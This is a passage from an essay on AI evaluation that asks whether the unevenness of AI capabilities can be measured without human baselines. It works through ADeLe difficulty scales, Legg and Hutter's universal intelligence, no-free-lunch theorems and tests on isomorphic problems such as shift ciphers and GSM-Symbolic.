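The researchers tested 15 models, and their ranking changed from one scale to another. Models that write out their reasoning before answering, including some fairly small ones, were better at logic, working with quantities and picking out relevant information. Knowledge depended much more on a model's size. A small reasoning model could therefore be ahead of a large ordinary one on some scales and behind it on others. Reasoning models also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300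 questions tested this.

Zhou and colleagues then used the levels to predict which questions each model would get right. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for tasks left out of the predictor's training and 75% for whole benchmarks left out of it. A language model that the researchers trained to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 84% on familiar tasks, but only 79% on new ones.

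These figures are good evidence that the levels capture part of what makes questions hard for models. The levels also predict success much better than an average score, which gives every question in a benchmark the same chance of success.

But good predictions don't show that levels on *different* scales are comparable, which they must be for us to call a model's profile uneven. Suppose we relabelled logic levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20. The predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees that split cases by thresholds, such as whether the logic level is above 3. Its predictions wouldn't change, because the levels would still be in the same order. But the abilities that the researchers read off the curves would change, and so would how uneven the profile looks. Good predictions therefore support the order of the levels within each scale, but not the claim that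 a 4 in logic equals a 4 in social understanding.

The models in the study are also old by now; the strongest was OpenAI's o1. Even these models solved a fair number of level-5 questions, so some of their estimated abilities were above 5. Measuring later models well would take harder questions.

### Failures that have nothing to do with ability

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to *propensities*, tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering questions without knowing the answer. More ability never makes a model do worse, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency, so they give each question a range of acceptable values instead of a single level.

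In one thought experiment, a system that slightly prefers red things has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $200, it chooses blue. If the blue pot holds $101, it may choose red. Both choices are trivial and would be at about the same level on a difficulty scale, yet the system could get one right and the other wrong.

Some jaggedness in language models could arise this way. In experiments on six model families, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from abilities and propensities together than from either alone. An uneven record on equally difficult questions therefore doesn't always reflect uneven ability. A model that told a man to walk to the repair shop might have lacked some understanding of repairs, or had a strong habit of recommending exercise for short trips.

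### What an evaluator still has to choose

The most obvious objection to ADeLe is that it depends on human input throughout. Its list of skills draws on human psychology and on research into animals and AI. Humans wrote the levels, five people checked the ratings, and the scale for how long a question takes uses the time a fully competent human would need.

Zhou and colleagues reply that human ratings aren't the final standard for the scales, which must also predict how models perform. This is a fair answer to the objection that the scales only record human prejudices about difficulty, but it doesn't make them independent of humans. The researchers train a separate predictor on each model's results, and it can learn that a model does well on questions that people consider demanding. A scale could therefore be based entirely on human ideas of difficulty and still be useful. ADeLe shows that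 an evaluator can measure a model without comparing its score with anyone else's, but it is weaker evidence against step 3 than the letter series.

Kt is defined without human raters, but it depends on the reference machine that runs the programs, among other choices. Hernández-Orallo discusses a task that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, which is to choose the panel with fewer dots from a pair. A program that counts the dots finds all pairs about equally easy. Another program throws random points at each panel and chooses the one where fewer points hit a dot. For that program, a pair is hard when the dots on the two panels cover similar total areas. Difficulty therefore still seems to be relative, but to the method used rather than to the species.

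Kt avoids this by using whichever acceptable program has the lowest total, even if no animal or AI works that way. But someone has to decide how accurate a program must be to count as acceptable. In Hernández-Orallo's version of the task, the program that throws points is right about 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, 75% with 10 and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies count 80% as success, which the program reaches with 50 points but not with 10. If the standard were 70%, 10 points would be enough, so the program would need fewer steps and the same task would count as easier.

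Difficulty is harder to define for a single question than for a whole task. The answer to both 6/3 and 1252/626 is 2. If either division were the entire task, the shortest program would print "2", and both would be equally easy. We can call 1252/626 harder only if we treat it as one of many divisions, so that a program has to be able to divide. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of a question relative to a task. In one of his versions, an evaluator starts with a low standard of accuracy and gradually raises it, looking each time for the program that meets it with the fewest resources. The difficulty of a question is measured by the resources used by the first of these programs that gets it right. Exceptions to a task's general pattern count as difficult, because a program that uses few resources can get them wrong and still do well overall.

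Oddly, under this definition the car question can be hard or easy depending on which other questions somebody chooses to group it with, regardless of how many people would get it right. Suppose the task is to answer questions about whether to walk or drive. The rule "walk if it is close" takes few computing resources and gets most of them right. Only a program that uses more would also check whether the car itself has to be at the destination, so the car question would be one of the hard ones, and a model that got only that question wrong would look fairly even. Now suppose the task is to say what people need to bring with them, such as a coat to the dry cleaner or a car to the repair shop. The car question would then be an ordinary example, and the same wrong answer would be a failure on something easy.

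## Breadth over all possible tasks

Whether the car question counts as hard can depend on which other questions somebody groups it with. One way to avoid this is to count every task that a computer program could set. That couldn't favour human abilities, because nobody would have chosen the tasks. Legg and Hutter defined machine intelligence this way in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and described their measure as "in no way anthropocentric".

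### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *environment* is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar when it is right. The best policy is to guess one head every time if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices they are biased may do better with another guess.

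The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Unlike Levin's Kt, it does not depend on how long the program runs.

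The weight of each environment is 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of K(μ) halves the weight, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 4-bit environment 1/16. Unequal weights are needed because the list of environments is infinite, and infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter think that choosing 10 is part of what we mean by intelligence, so they want agents that prefer simple explanations to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of measuring performance across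 many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Complexity is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter point out that an environment could have a very complicated structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The weights therefore don't show which environments are hard, and Υ, unlike Hernández-Orallo's generality measure, can't distinguish an agent that fails at hard tasks from one that fails at easy tasks.

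The definition ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, has a very low Υ because it only plays chess. A crude program that records which action has worked best after each observation has a higher Υ because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person's Υ might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses.

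Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter propose estimating it by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they produce and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

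### A sum and a spread

Υ is a weighted sum, so agents with very different profiles can have the same Υ. Suppose there were only three environments, X, Y and Z. The shortest program for X is 1 bit long, so X has a weight of 0.5. The shortest programs for Y and Z are each 2 bits long, so each has a weight of 0.25.

| Agent | X | Y | Z | Υ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 bits |
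| Narrow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Odd | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

A very high Υ rules out some kinds of unevenness, because an agent must do well in most simple environments to get one. But the agent can still fail completely in more complicated ones. Failing in a 20-bit environment would lower its score by at most about a millionth of a point, and 20 bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text. An environment in which somebody asks in English about driving to a repair shop would need far more bits. The failures that led people to call AI jagged would therefore barely affect Υ.

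Measuring evenness requires a separate measure of spread. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed one in 2010 under the name "intellectual breadth". The last column of the table illustrates the general idea with *entropy*, a standard way to measure how widely something is spread. If p is the share of an agent's Υ that comes from one environment, the entropy is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Narrow gets all of its Υ from X, so its entropy is 0. Level gets half from X and a quarter each from Y and Z, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

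But this entropy also depends on the weights. An agent that scored 0.25 on X and 0.5 on both Y and Z would get a third of its Υ from each environment. Its entropy would be about 1.58 bits, higher than Level's, even though Level's scores are equal. Giving X, Y and Z equal weights would fix this, but equal weights don't work for an infinite list and cause trouble even for a finite one.

### When every problem counts the same

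In 1997, Wolpert and Macready proved that any two methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. This result is called a "no free lunch" theorem.

For example, if each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A method opens one box at a time until it finds a coin, and its next choice can depend on the contents of the boxes already opened. The table counts the arrangements in which a method finds its first coin at each stage.

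| First coin found in | Any method, all 8 arrangements | Order 1, 2, 3, if boxes 1 and 2 always match | Order 1, 3, 2, if boxes 1 and 2 always match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first box opened | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The second box opened | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The third box opened | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No box | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all eight arrangements count equally, an empty first box gives no information about the other two, so no method can do better than another. If boxes 1 and 2 always match, only four arrangements remain. Some methods are then better than others, because a method that finds box 1 empty can skip box 2 and go straight to box 3.

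In the first column, every method that follows a fixed rule has the same average and the same spread of results: four quick successes, two slower ones, one slower still and one failure. Methods differ in which arrangements they solve quickly, but their results are equally uneven. If we counted all problems equally, we therefore couldn't call any system more jagged than another.

Real tasks probably don't meet the theorem's assumption. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that "every possible problem" means a uniform distribution over problems, while our universe is a specialised environment because of its laws of physics. Here, we can often use the contents of one box to predict something about the next. Legg and Hutter respond similarly to critics who say the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They say the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, Υ,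 because they don't weight environments equally.

So the theorem allows for breadth only if some problems count for more than others. Goldfeder and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it. They argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a finite set of tasks, because dividing the energy among infinitely many would leave almost none for each. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. A person who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for each book. The argument is stronger for tasks that have nothing in common, and an unrestricted list would contain many of them.

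### Whose computer?

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on program length, which depends on the computer that runs the program, which they call the *reference machine*. It has to be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many of these, and a task that takes a long program on one may take a short program on another.

Suppose that two machines disagree about tasks A and B, and that two agents can each do one of these tasks perfectly and nothing else:

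| | Shortest program for A | Shortest program for B | Υ of the agent that does only A | Υ of the agent that does only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 2 bits | 10 bits | 0.25 | about 0.001 |
| Machine 2 | 10 bits | 2 bits | about 0.001 | 0.25 |

The first agent is about 250 times as intelligent as the second on Machine 1. The ratio reverses on Machine 2, although the agents are the same and neither comparison uses a human baseline.

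A universal machine can run any program written for another universal machine with a translator program in front of it. The lengths of the shortest programs for a task on the two machines can therefore differ by no more than the length of the translator, whatever the task is. This result is called the *invariance theorem*. In the example, the translators must be at least 8 bits long.

This guarantee is good for some purposes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses an ideal predictor that, like Υ, gives simple explanations more weight. According to the paper, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A hundred extra mistakes in a million predictions matter very little.

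The guarantee is much weaker for Υ, because K is in the exponent. A difference of 8 bits changes a weight by a factor of 256, and 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The shortest programs contribute most to the sum, and a fixed number of extra bits changes their length by the largest proportion.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition has the highest possible Υ if it uses the same reference machine as the test.

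In one proof, Leike and Hutter suppose that AIXI begins by pressing a left-hand button. They consider an environment in which an agent that presses left first never gets a reward, while an agent that does anything else first gets the maximum reward forever. They show that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI's Υ is at most 0.001, while an agent that starts by pressing right has a Υ of at least 0.999.

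For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, we can also choose a reference machine that brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried to do so by ranking machines according to how easily they simulate each other, but found that no such ranking exists. We could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard. This rule may also exclude few machines. One of the bad machines makes AIXI follow an arbitrary routine as long as the routine's expected reward stays above 0.001, and that machine can still run the original machine's programs with about 10 extra bits.

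The machines people would actually choose might still give similar results, as Legg and Hutter expected. But people would probably pick a machine because its basic operations seem simple to them, so human judgement would still affect the weights.

We can compare two agents without weighting tasks if one dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This sometimes works on a short list of tasks. For example, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. Leike and Hutter prove that it never works when the list contains all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then gives one the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Another environment reverses those rewards, so neither agent dominates.

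The same trick makes every agent look extremely uneven. For any agent with a fixed first move, one environment gives the maximum reward for that move and another gives nothing, so every profile on the full list contains both a perfect score and a zero. Using the full list removes human choices, but we can't use it to measure how agents differ in unevenness.

### Does generality need a distribution?

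Majumdar (2026) generalizes the dependence on weights in *The Relativity of AGI*. He claims that a system can be general only relative to a *task distribution*, which gives each task a probability of coming up. On this view, calling a system generally intelligent without naming a distribution is undefined, like calling a train early without specifying its timetable.

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a resource budget. A system has to satisfy nine conditions. The breadth condition requires a high enough chance of reaching a pass mark on a task drawn at random, such as a 95% chance of scoring at least 0.8.

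His first theorem states that a system can be AGI under one task distribution but not under another. To prove it, he takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and defines a distribution for each that contains only that task. With a suitable pass mark, the system passes under the first distribution and fails under the second.

This follows from the definition, but mostly because he put a distribution into it. The result also shows that a system can meet his condition for breadth by doing a single task, which few people would call breadth. The proof also has a gap, because a pass mark between the two scores settles the breadth condition but not some of the others, such as the requirement that earlier practice improve the system's results. A more suitable example would probably fix this.

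Generality can also be defined without a distribution, by requiring a system to reach the pass mark on every task in the family. Majumdar himself mentions this worst-case version and calls it "formally well-defined", so it doesn't follow that generality has no distribution-free meaning. One of his later theorems shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. If a system scores 0.95 on every task, its average is 0.95 however we weight the tasks, and we can call it general over that list without naming a distribution.

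Majumdar rejects the worst-case version because no system would pass on a rich enough list, and because somebody could make any system fail by adding one hostile task. No system passes on the list of all computable environments, since one of them never gives any reward. But these are reasons to think that the worst-case version is useless, not that it is undefined, because a standard that no system can meet still has a meaning.

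He also overstates how fragile generality is. The paper's summary says that "arbitrarily small" changes to a distribution can make a system stop being AGI, but the theorem behind this requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows 5% failures and a system fails on 1% of tasks. It would stop being AGI only if a task it fails were given a little over 4% of the total weight. The change therefore can't be arbitrarily small, though one this large might easily happen when people start using a system for something new.

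The more modest claim that breadth is relative to tasks still holds, and the argument for it doesn't involve people. Unless a system does equally well on every task, its average performance depends on how much each task counts, and even its worst-case performance has to be measured over some list of tasks.

### Are people general?

The dispute about whether general intelligence exists anywhere extends to humans. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is specialised. They say we are good at the tasks that mattered to our ancestors' survival, and that our intelligence feels general to us because we can't perceive our blind spots.

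Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. They say that he is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They describe the program's advantage as objective, but a program's win over Carlsen only shows that he is weak compared with chess programs, which are another baseline. To avoid relying on a baseline, they would need something like the minimum computation that good chess requires, and they don't give a figure.

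Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed with LeCun. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two accused LeCun's side of confusing *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. They argue that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, so it is general in the same sense as a Turing machine. Hassabis calls brains "extremely general".

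Something close to this is true. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience could carry out any computer program one step at a time. But so could a 1980s home computer with unlimited storage, and nobody would call that computer generally intelligent. Being able to carry out any program doesn't mean being able to find the right one, and it doesn't distinguish people from machines that are good at very little. Hassabis and Musk are making a claim about learning, which is more demanding, but their appeal to Turing machines doesn't support that claim.

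Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately as powerful as Turing machines, which they doubt, people have finite time, memory and attention. There are so many possible functions (rules that give an output for every input) that we can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them.

Ten characters of 8 bits each are enough to write 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, different yes-or-no questions. Almost every possible way of answering them has no pattern, so a system could only store it as a list of answers. That list would take about 150 billion terabytes, which is more memory than any brain or computer has.

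But the same arithmetic makes every finite system almost equally narrow, because a person, a language model and a pocket calculator can each represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all functions. Nearly all the functions that none of them can represent are meaningless lists of answers that nobody would want. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the result depends on giving patternless problems the same weight as all others. It shows that people aren't general over everything, but we can learn very little from it about how general they are over tasks that somebody might have a reason to do.

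Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at every important human task and could also do useful things that people can't. They suggest measuring it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That speed can be measured without reference to people. But although they criticize the human baseline, they still use it to define their goal for AI, which is to "exceed humans at anything important that we can do".

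### Breadth within a range

Chollet, who designed the first ARC puzzles, agrees that human intelligence is specialised but draws a different lesson from this. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested people on running, swimming and throwing a basketball, those who did well on one test would tend to do well on the others, so we could speak of general fitness. But the human body can't survive on Venus, in the atmosphere of Jupiter or in most of the universe.

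Chollet also finds it remarkable that bodies adapted to the East African savanna can climb Everest and swim across lakes. He thinks minds are similar, because they evolved for a few purposes but can also play the piano and do linear algebra. In his view, generality is therefore a matter of degree and always relative to a *scope*, the range of tasks somebody has in mind.

Chollet therefore defends measuring AI within the human range. If human intelligence were an example of a universal method, that method would be the right goal for AI research, and studying the human brain could be the quickest way to find it. If it is instead a broad ability that works on human-relevant tasks and not much else, building something like it is an "anthropocentric pursuit", and human tasks and human intelligence are the right reference. He adds that we have little idea how to recognise any other kind of intelligence.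 People readily call language and tool use intelligent, but not octopus camouflage, although it is complex and highly adaptable.

That is a good reason to include human tasks, but a weaker reason to grade their difficulty by human performance, because choosing tasks and choosing how to measure difficulty are separate decisions. An evaluator could restrict a test to puzzles that people care about and still measure each puzzle's difficulty by the computation it requires. A company that builds robots for the sea floor could choose a set of tasks that includes almost nothing people do.

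Chollet's own examples show that human abilities are uneven even on problems that people can easily understand. People do very well at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much less well in three, and are effectively unable to do them in four. In the travelling salesman problem, they quickly find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a flat map. But when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest remaining point each time, even though checking every possible route would take the same amount of work for both problems.

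## Unequal performance on versions of the same problem

People find short routes through a map much more easily than long ones, but the two problems may reward different methods, so the gap in performance could come from the problems. A stricter test uses two problems with the same structure and the same solution steps. If a system solves one and fails the other, the gap can't come from a difference between the problems, so it seems to come from the system. This test doesn't require knowing how hard either problem is or how people did on it.

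Unequal performance on versions of the same problem is probably the best argument that some unevenness doesn't depend on an outside scale of difficulty. Step 2 of the relative argument requires a common scale because one task may be harder than another. But two versions of one problem are meant to be equally hard, so performance on them can be compared without knowing how hard they are.

### How the test works

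An evaluator writes versions of a problem that change its names, story or other details but keep the same solution steps. These versions are called *isomorphic problems*. The evaluator then measures the system's success rate on each one. The system's unevenness is the standard deviation of those success rates, which is 0 if the system does equally well on every version.

The evaluator grades every version the same way, which removes most of the difficulty of comparing scores. If a system scores 0.8 on one version and 0.4 on another, a stricter grader might report a wider gap, but no regrading that preserves the order of the scores can make them equal. The test can therefore show that a system is uneven, although how uneven depends on the grading.

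A spread of 0 doesn't show ability, because a system that fails every version also has a spread of 0. A system that guesses will get some versions right and others wrong by luck. An evaluator can account for this luck by asking each version many times, or by making a language model always choose its most likely next word.

### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks of this kind. They expected the models' training in predicting the next word to affect their performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

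One task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 1, *cat* becomes *dbu*. To read a message, you move every letter back by the same number of places, and this procedure works for all 25 possible shifts. The researchers encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each shift, told the models the shift and showed them an example.

| Shift | Where it appears | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
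|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explanations of how ciphers work | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 2% |
| 3 | Accounts of Julius Caesar, who used it | 76% |
| 13 | Online forums, to hide spoilers | 51% |
| Any other | Rare | Under 3% |

Someone might say that larger shifts are harder because they take more counting. But then a shift of 3 should be harder than a shift of 2, and GPT-4 did far better at it. If difficulty rose or fell steadily with the size of the shift, the scores could not go from 82% to 2% and back up to 76%. How often people use each shift is a much better guide, since 1, 3 and 13 were the three most common in a large sample of web text. (The match isn't perfect. A shift of 13 was by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.)

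Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 joined the first letters of a list of words correctly 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. It sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. The web sample contained about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, it contained about as many mentions of ascending order as of descending order, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending, so sorting backwards is not hard for it in general.

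The researchers also kept the cipher the same and varied the answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was a jumble of words. In many of its mistakes, GPT-4 replaced an unlikely sentence with a more likely one. For example, when the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it changed *owl* to *own*.

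McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of English. Only one answer fits a cipher, so the first factor would settle the matter for a model that understood the cipher perfectly. A model with an imperfect grasp of it will give several answers some chance of fitting, and then the second factor matters. Suppose the first factor is 100 times larger for *owl* than for *own*, but the second is 10,000 times larger for *own*. Their product is then 100 times larger for *own*. The researchers claim only that a system trained to predict text should tend to behave as if it did this calculation, not that models actually do it.

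Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) extend the idea to jaggedness as a whole in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, arguing that AI is unreliable at whatever its training data leaves out, such as the private thinking behind what people write. The cipher results fit this explanation well. They also show how humans can help cause unevenness without being the standard it is measured against. People wrote the text that made a shift of 3 common, but the gap between 76% and 2% would exist even if no one had ever tried to decode either message.

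### What changed with a reasoning model

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks closed. The model got 100% of acronyms made from first letters right, and 99.9% of those made from second letters. But its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On the ciphers, it ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

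Differences in performance can be hard to see when scores are near perfect, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare later letters, it did much better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the shift cipher task, o1 decoded likely sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but it decoded less likely sentences better with 13, the common shift.

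They also counted *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In its hidden reasoning, o1 used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have missed that the rare version took more work.

### School problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on arithmetic word problems, a more ordinary task for a chatbot than ciphers. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers.

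Most models did better on the original questions than on the new versions. The score of Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and o1-preview's from 96% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o's was almost unchanged, at 95% and 94.9%. The researchers suggest that some models may have seen the original questions in training. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers.

The paper's results also allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, of how much of the unevenness is between versions of the same problem. The 5,000 questions form 50 sets, each with one version of every problem. If Gemma2-9B solved either all versions of a problem or none, it would get the same score on every set. If it had the same 79.1% chance on every question, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The actual figure was 3.0. Dividing the square of 3.0 by the square of 4.1 gives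 the share of the variation in its right and wrong answers that was between versions of the same problem, about 54%. The other 46% was between problems. For GPT-4o, about 72% was between versions, although it made few mistakes.

So when these models got a school problem wrong, they could often solve it with different details. Luck explains little of this, because the researchers made almost all the models choose their most likely next word each time. (They could not do this with the o1 models.)

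Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models probably can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) think the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. They retested 20 of the models with a method that treats results on the 50 versions of a problem as related. The difference in performance between the original questions and the new versions was statistically significant for only eight models.

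Whether the falls in score are statistically significant depends on how an analyst treats the original 100 questions. Each question is worth one point, so o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points amounts to about three questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact in their test, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the falls would not be significant under other assumptions. A difference that isn't significant may still be real. The dispute concerns only the average fall from the originals to the new versions, not the variation among the new versions.

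More importantly for the same-problem test, Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. Multiplying 47 by 86 takes more steps than multiplying 4 by 8, so some of the versions were not quite the same problem. Once the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant falls were no longer significant.

The causes also differed between models. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, stopped doing worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2B, an even weaker model, improved when the prompt made it list the quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of them. For two others, including Gemma2-9B, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training.

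### How much remains in later models

Reasoning models have narrowed these gaps without removing them. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested them on "Alice in Wonderland" problems, short puzzles about the people in Alice's life. The best-known one gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. Medium-sized reasoning models did much better than the largest ordinary language models. But the scores of models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning still varied widely across six versions with the same structure.

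*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 school problems with seven kinds of change, each at several strengths. Earlier researchers had reported large effects on such problems, for example that reordering the premises cut accuracy by more than 30%. In the 2026 tests, the stronger models mostly coped with changes in wording and format, and only the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting information.

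This is good evidence that better models perform more evenly on school arithmetic, but weaker evidence that they do so in general, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to be uneven, as o1's results on acronyms and sorting showed.

### People are uneven too

People also perform unequally on versions of the same problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared this puzzle with disguised versions, including some where monsters pass globes of different sizes to each other and others where the monsters keep their globes but change their sizes.

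Every position and every legal move in one version has a counterpart in the others, so the solutions have the same number of steps. Yet people took, on average, 16 times as long to solve some versions as others. The researchers traced the difference largely to memory. Solvers have to plan two moves ahead, which is harder when the rules take effort to remember.

The content of an argument also affects how well people judge its logic. "All roses need water, and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion, and people accept such arguments more readily than invalid ones with false conclusions. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same tendency in people and language models. Both reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logic. But people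 did much worse than large models on one of the three kinds of problem, which involves choosing cards to turn over to check a rule.

As with the mazes, people's performance here looks uneven even when we don't compare them with another kind of mind, and this time we don't need a scale of difficulty to see it.

These results don't show whether people or models are more uneven, because a ratio of solution times can't be compared with a difference in success rates, and McCoy and colleagues gave their ciphers only to models. They expect that people would do about equally well with any shift, because a person who understands one shift cipher can usually apply the same procedure to another. But they also cite a study in which bilingual people solved mathematics problems better in the language they had practised them in, so wording can affect people's performance too.

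Comparing people and language models fairly would be hard. A language model can start afresh on each version, but a person who has solved one version may find the next one easier, so researchers often have to give different versions to different people.

### Who decides what counts as the same problem?

Mitchell calls failures on reworded questions a clear illustration of jaggedness. But in The Yale Review she describes the two wordings as "(to a human) equivalent". A defender of the relative view could argue that the example still depends on human judgement if people decide which problems are the same.

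In some cases, whether two problems are the same doesn't depend on what people notice. Somebody who read about the pegs and then the monsters might well not realise that the puzzles were identical, but a person or a computer could check by matching up the positions and moves.

However, the evaluator has to choose which procedure to use as the standard. A short program can decode any of the 25 shift ciphers if it is given the size of the shift, so for that program they are all one problem. A solver that memorised a separate table of letters for each shift would face 25 problems, because knowing one table wouldn't help with the next. GPT-4's scores suggest that it was closer to the second kind of solver. Calling it uneven means that it had not learned a procedure that would have covered every case. That is a fact about GPT-4, but the evaluator finds it by choosing the general procedure as the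 standard.

How much performance varies also depends on which versions are tested. GPT-4's success rates have a standard deviation of about 0.13 across shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but about 0.23 across all 25 shifts.

With word problems, it is more debatable whether two versions are the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues added remarks that were not supposed to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. When problems included such remarks, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

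Small kiwis are still kiwis, so that example seems fair. In another problem, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably assume that it matters. Without results from people, we can't tell how many of the failures came from unclear questions. Even when the question is clear, the longer version adds the step of working out that the remark is irrelevant.

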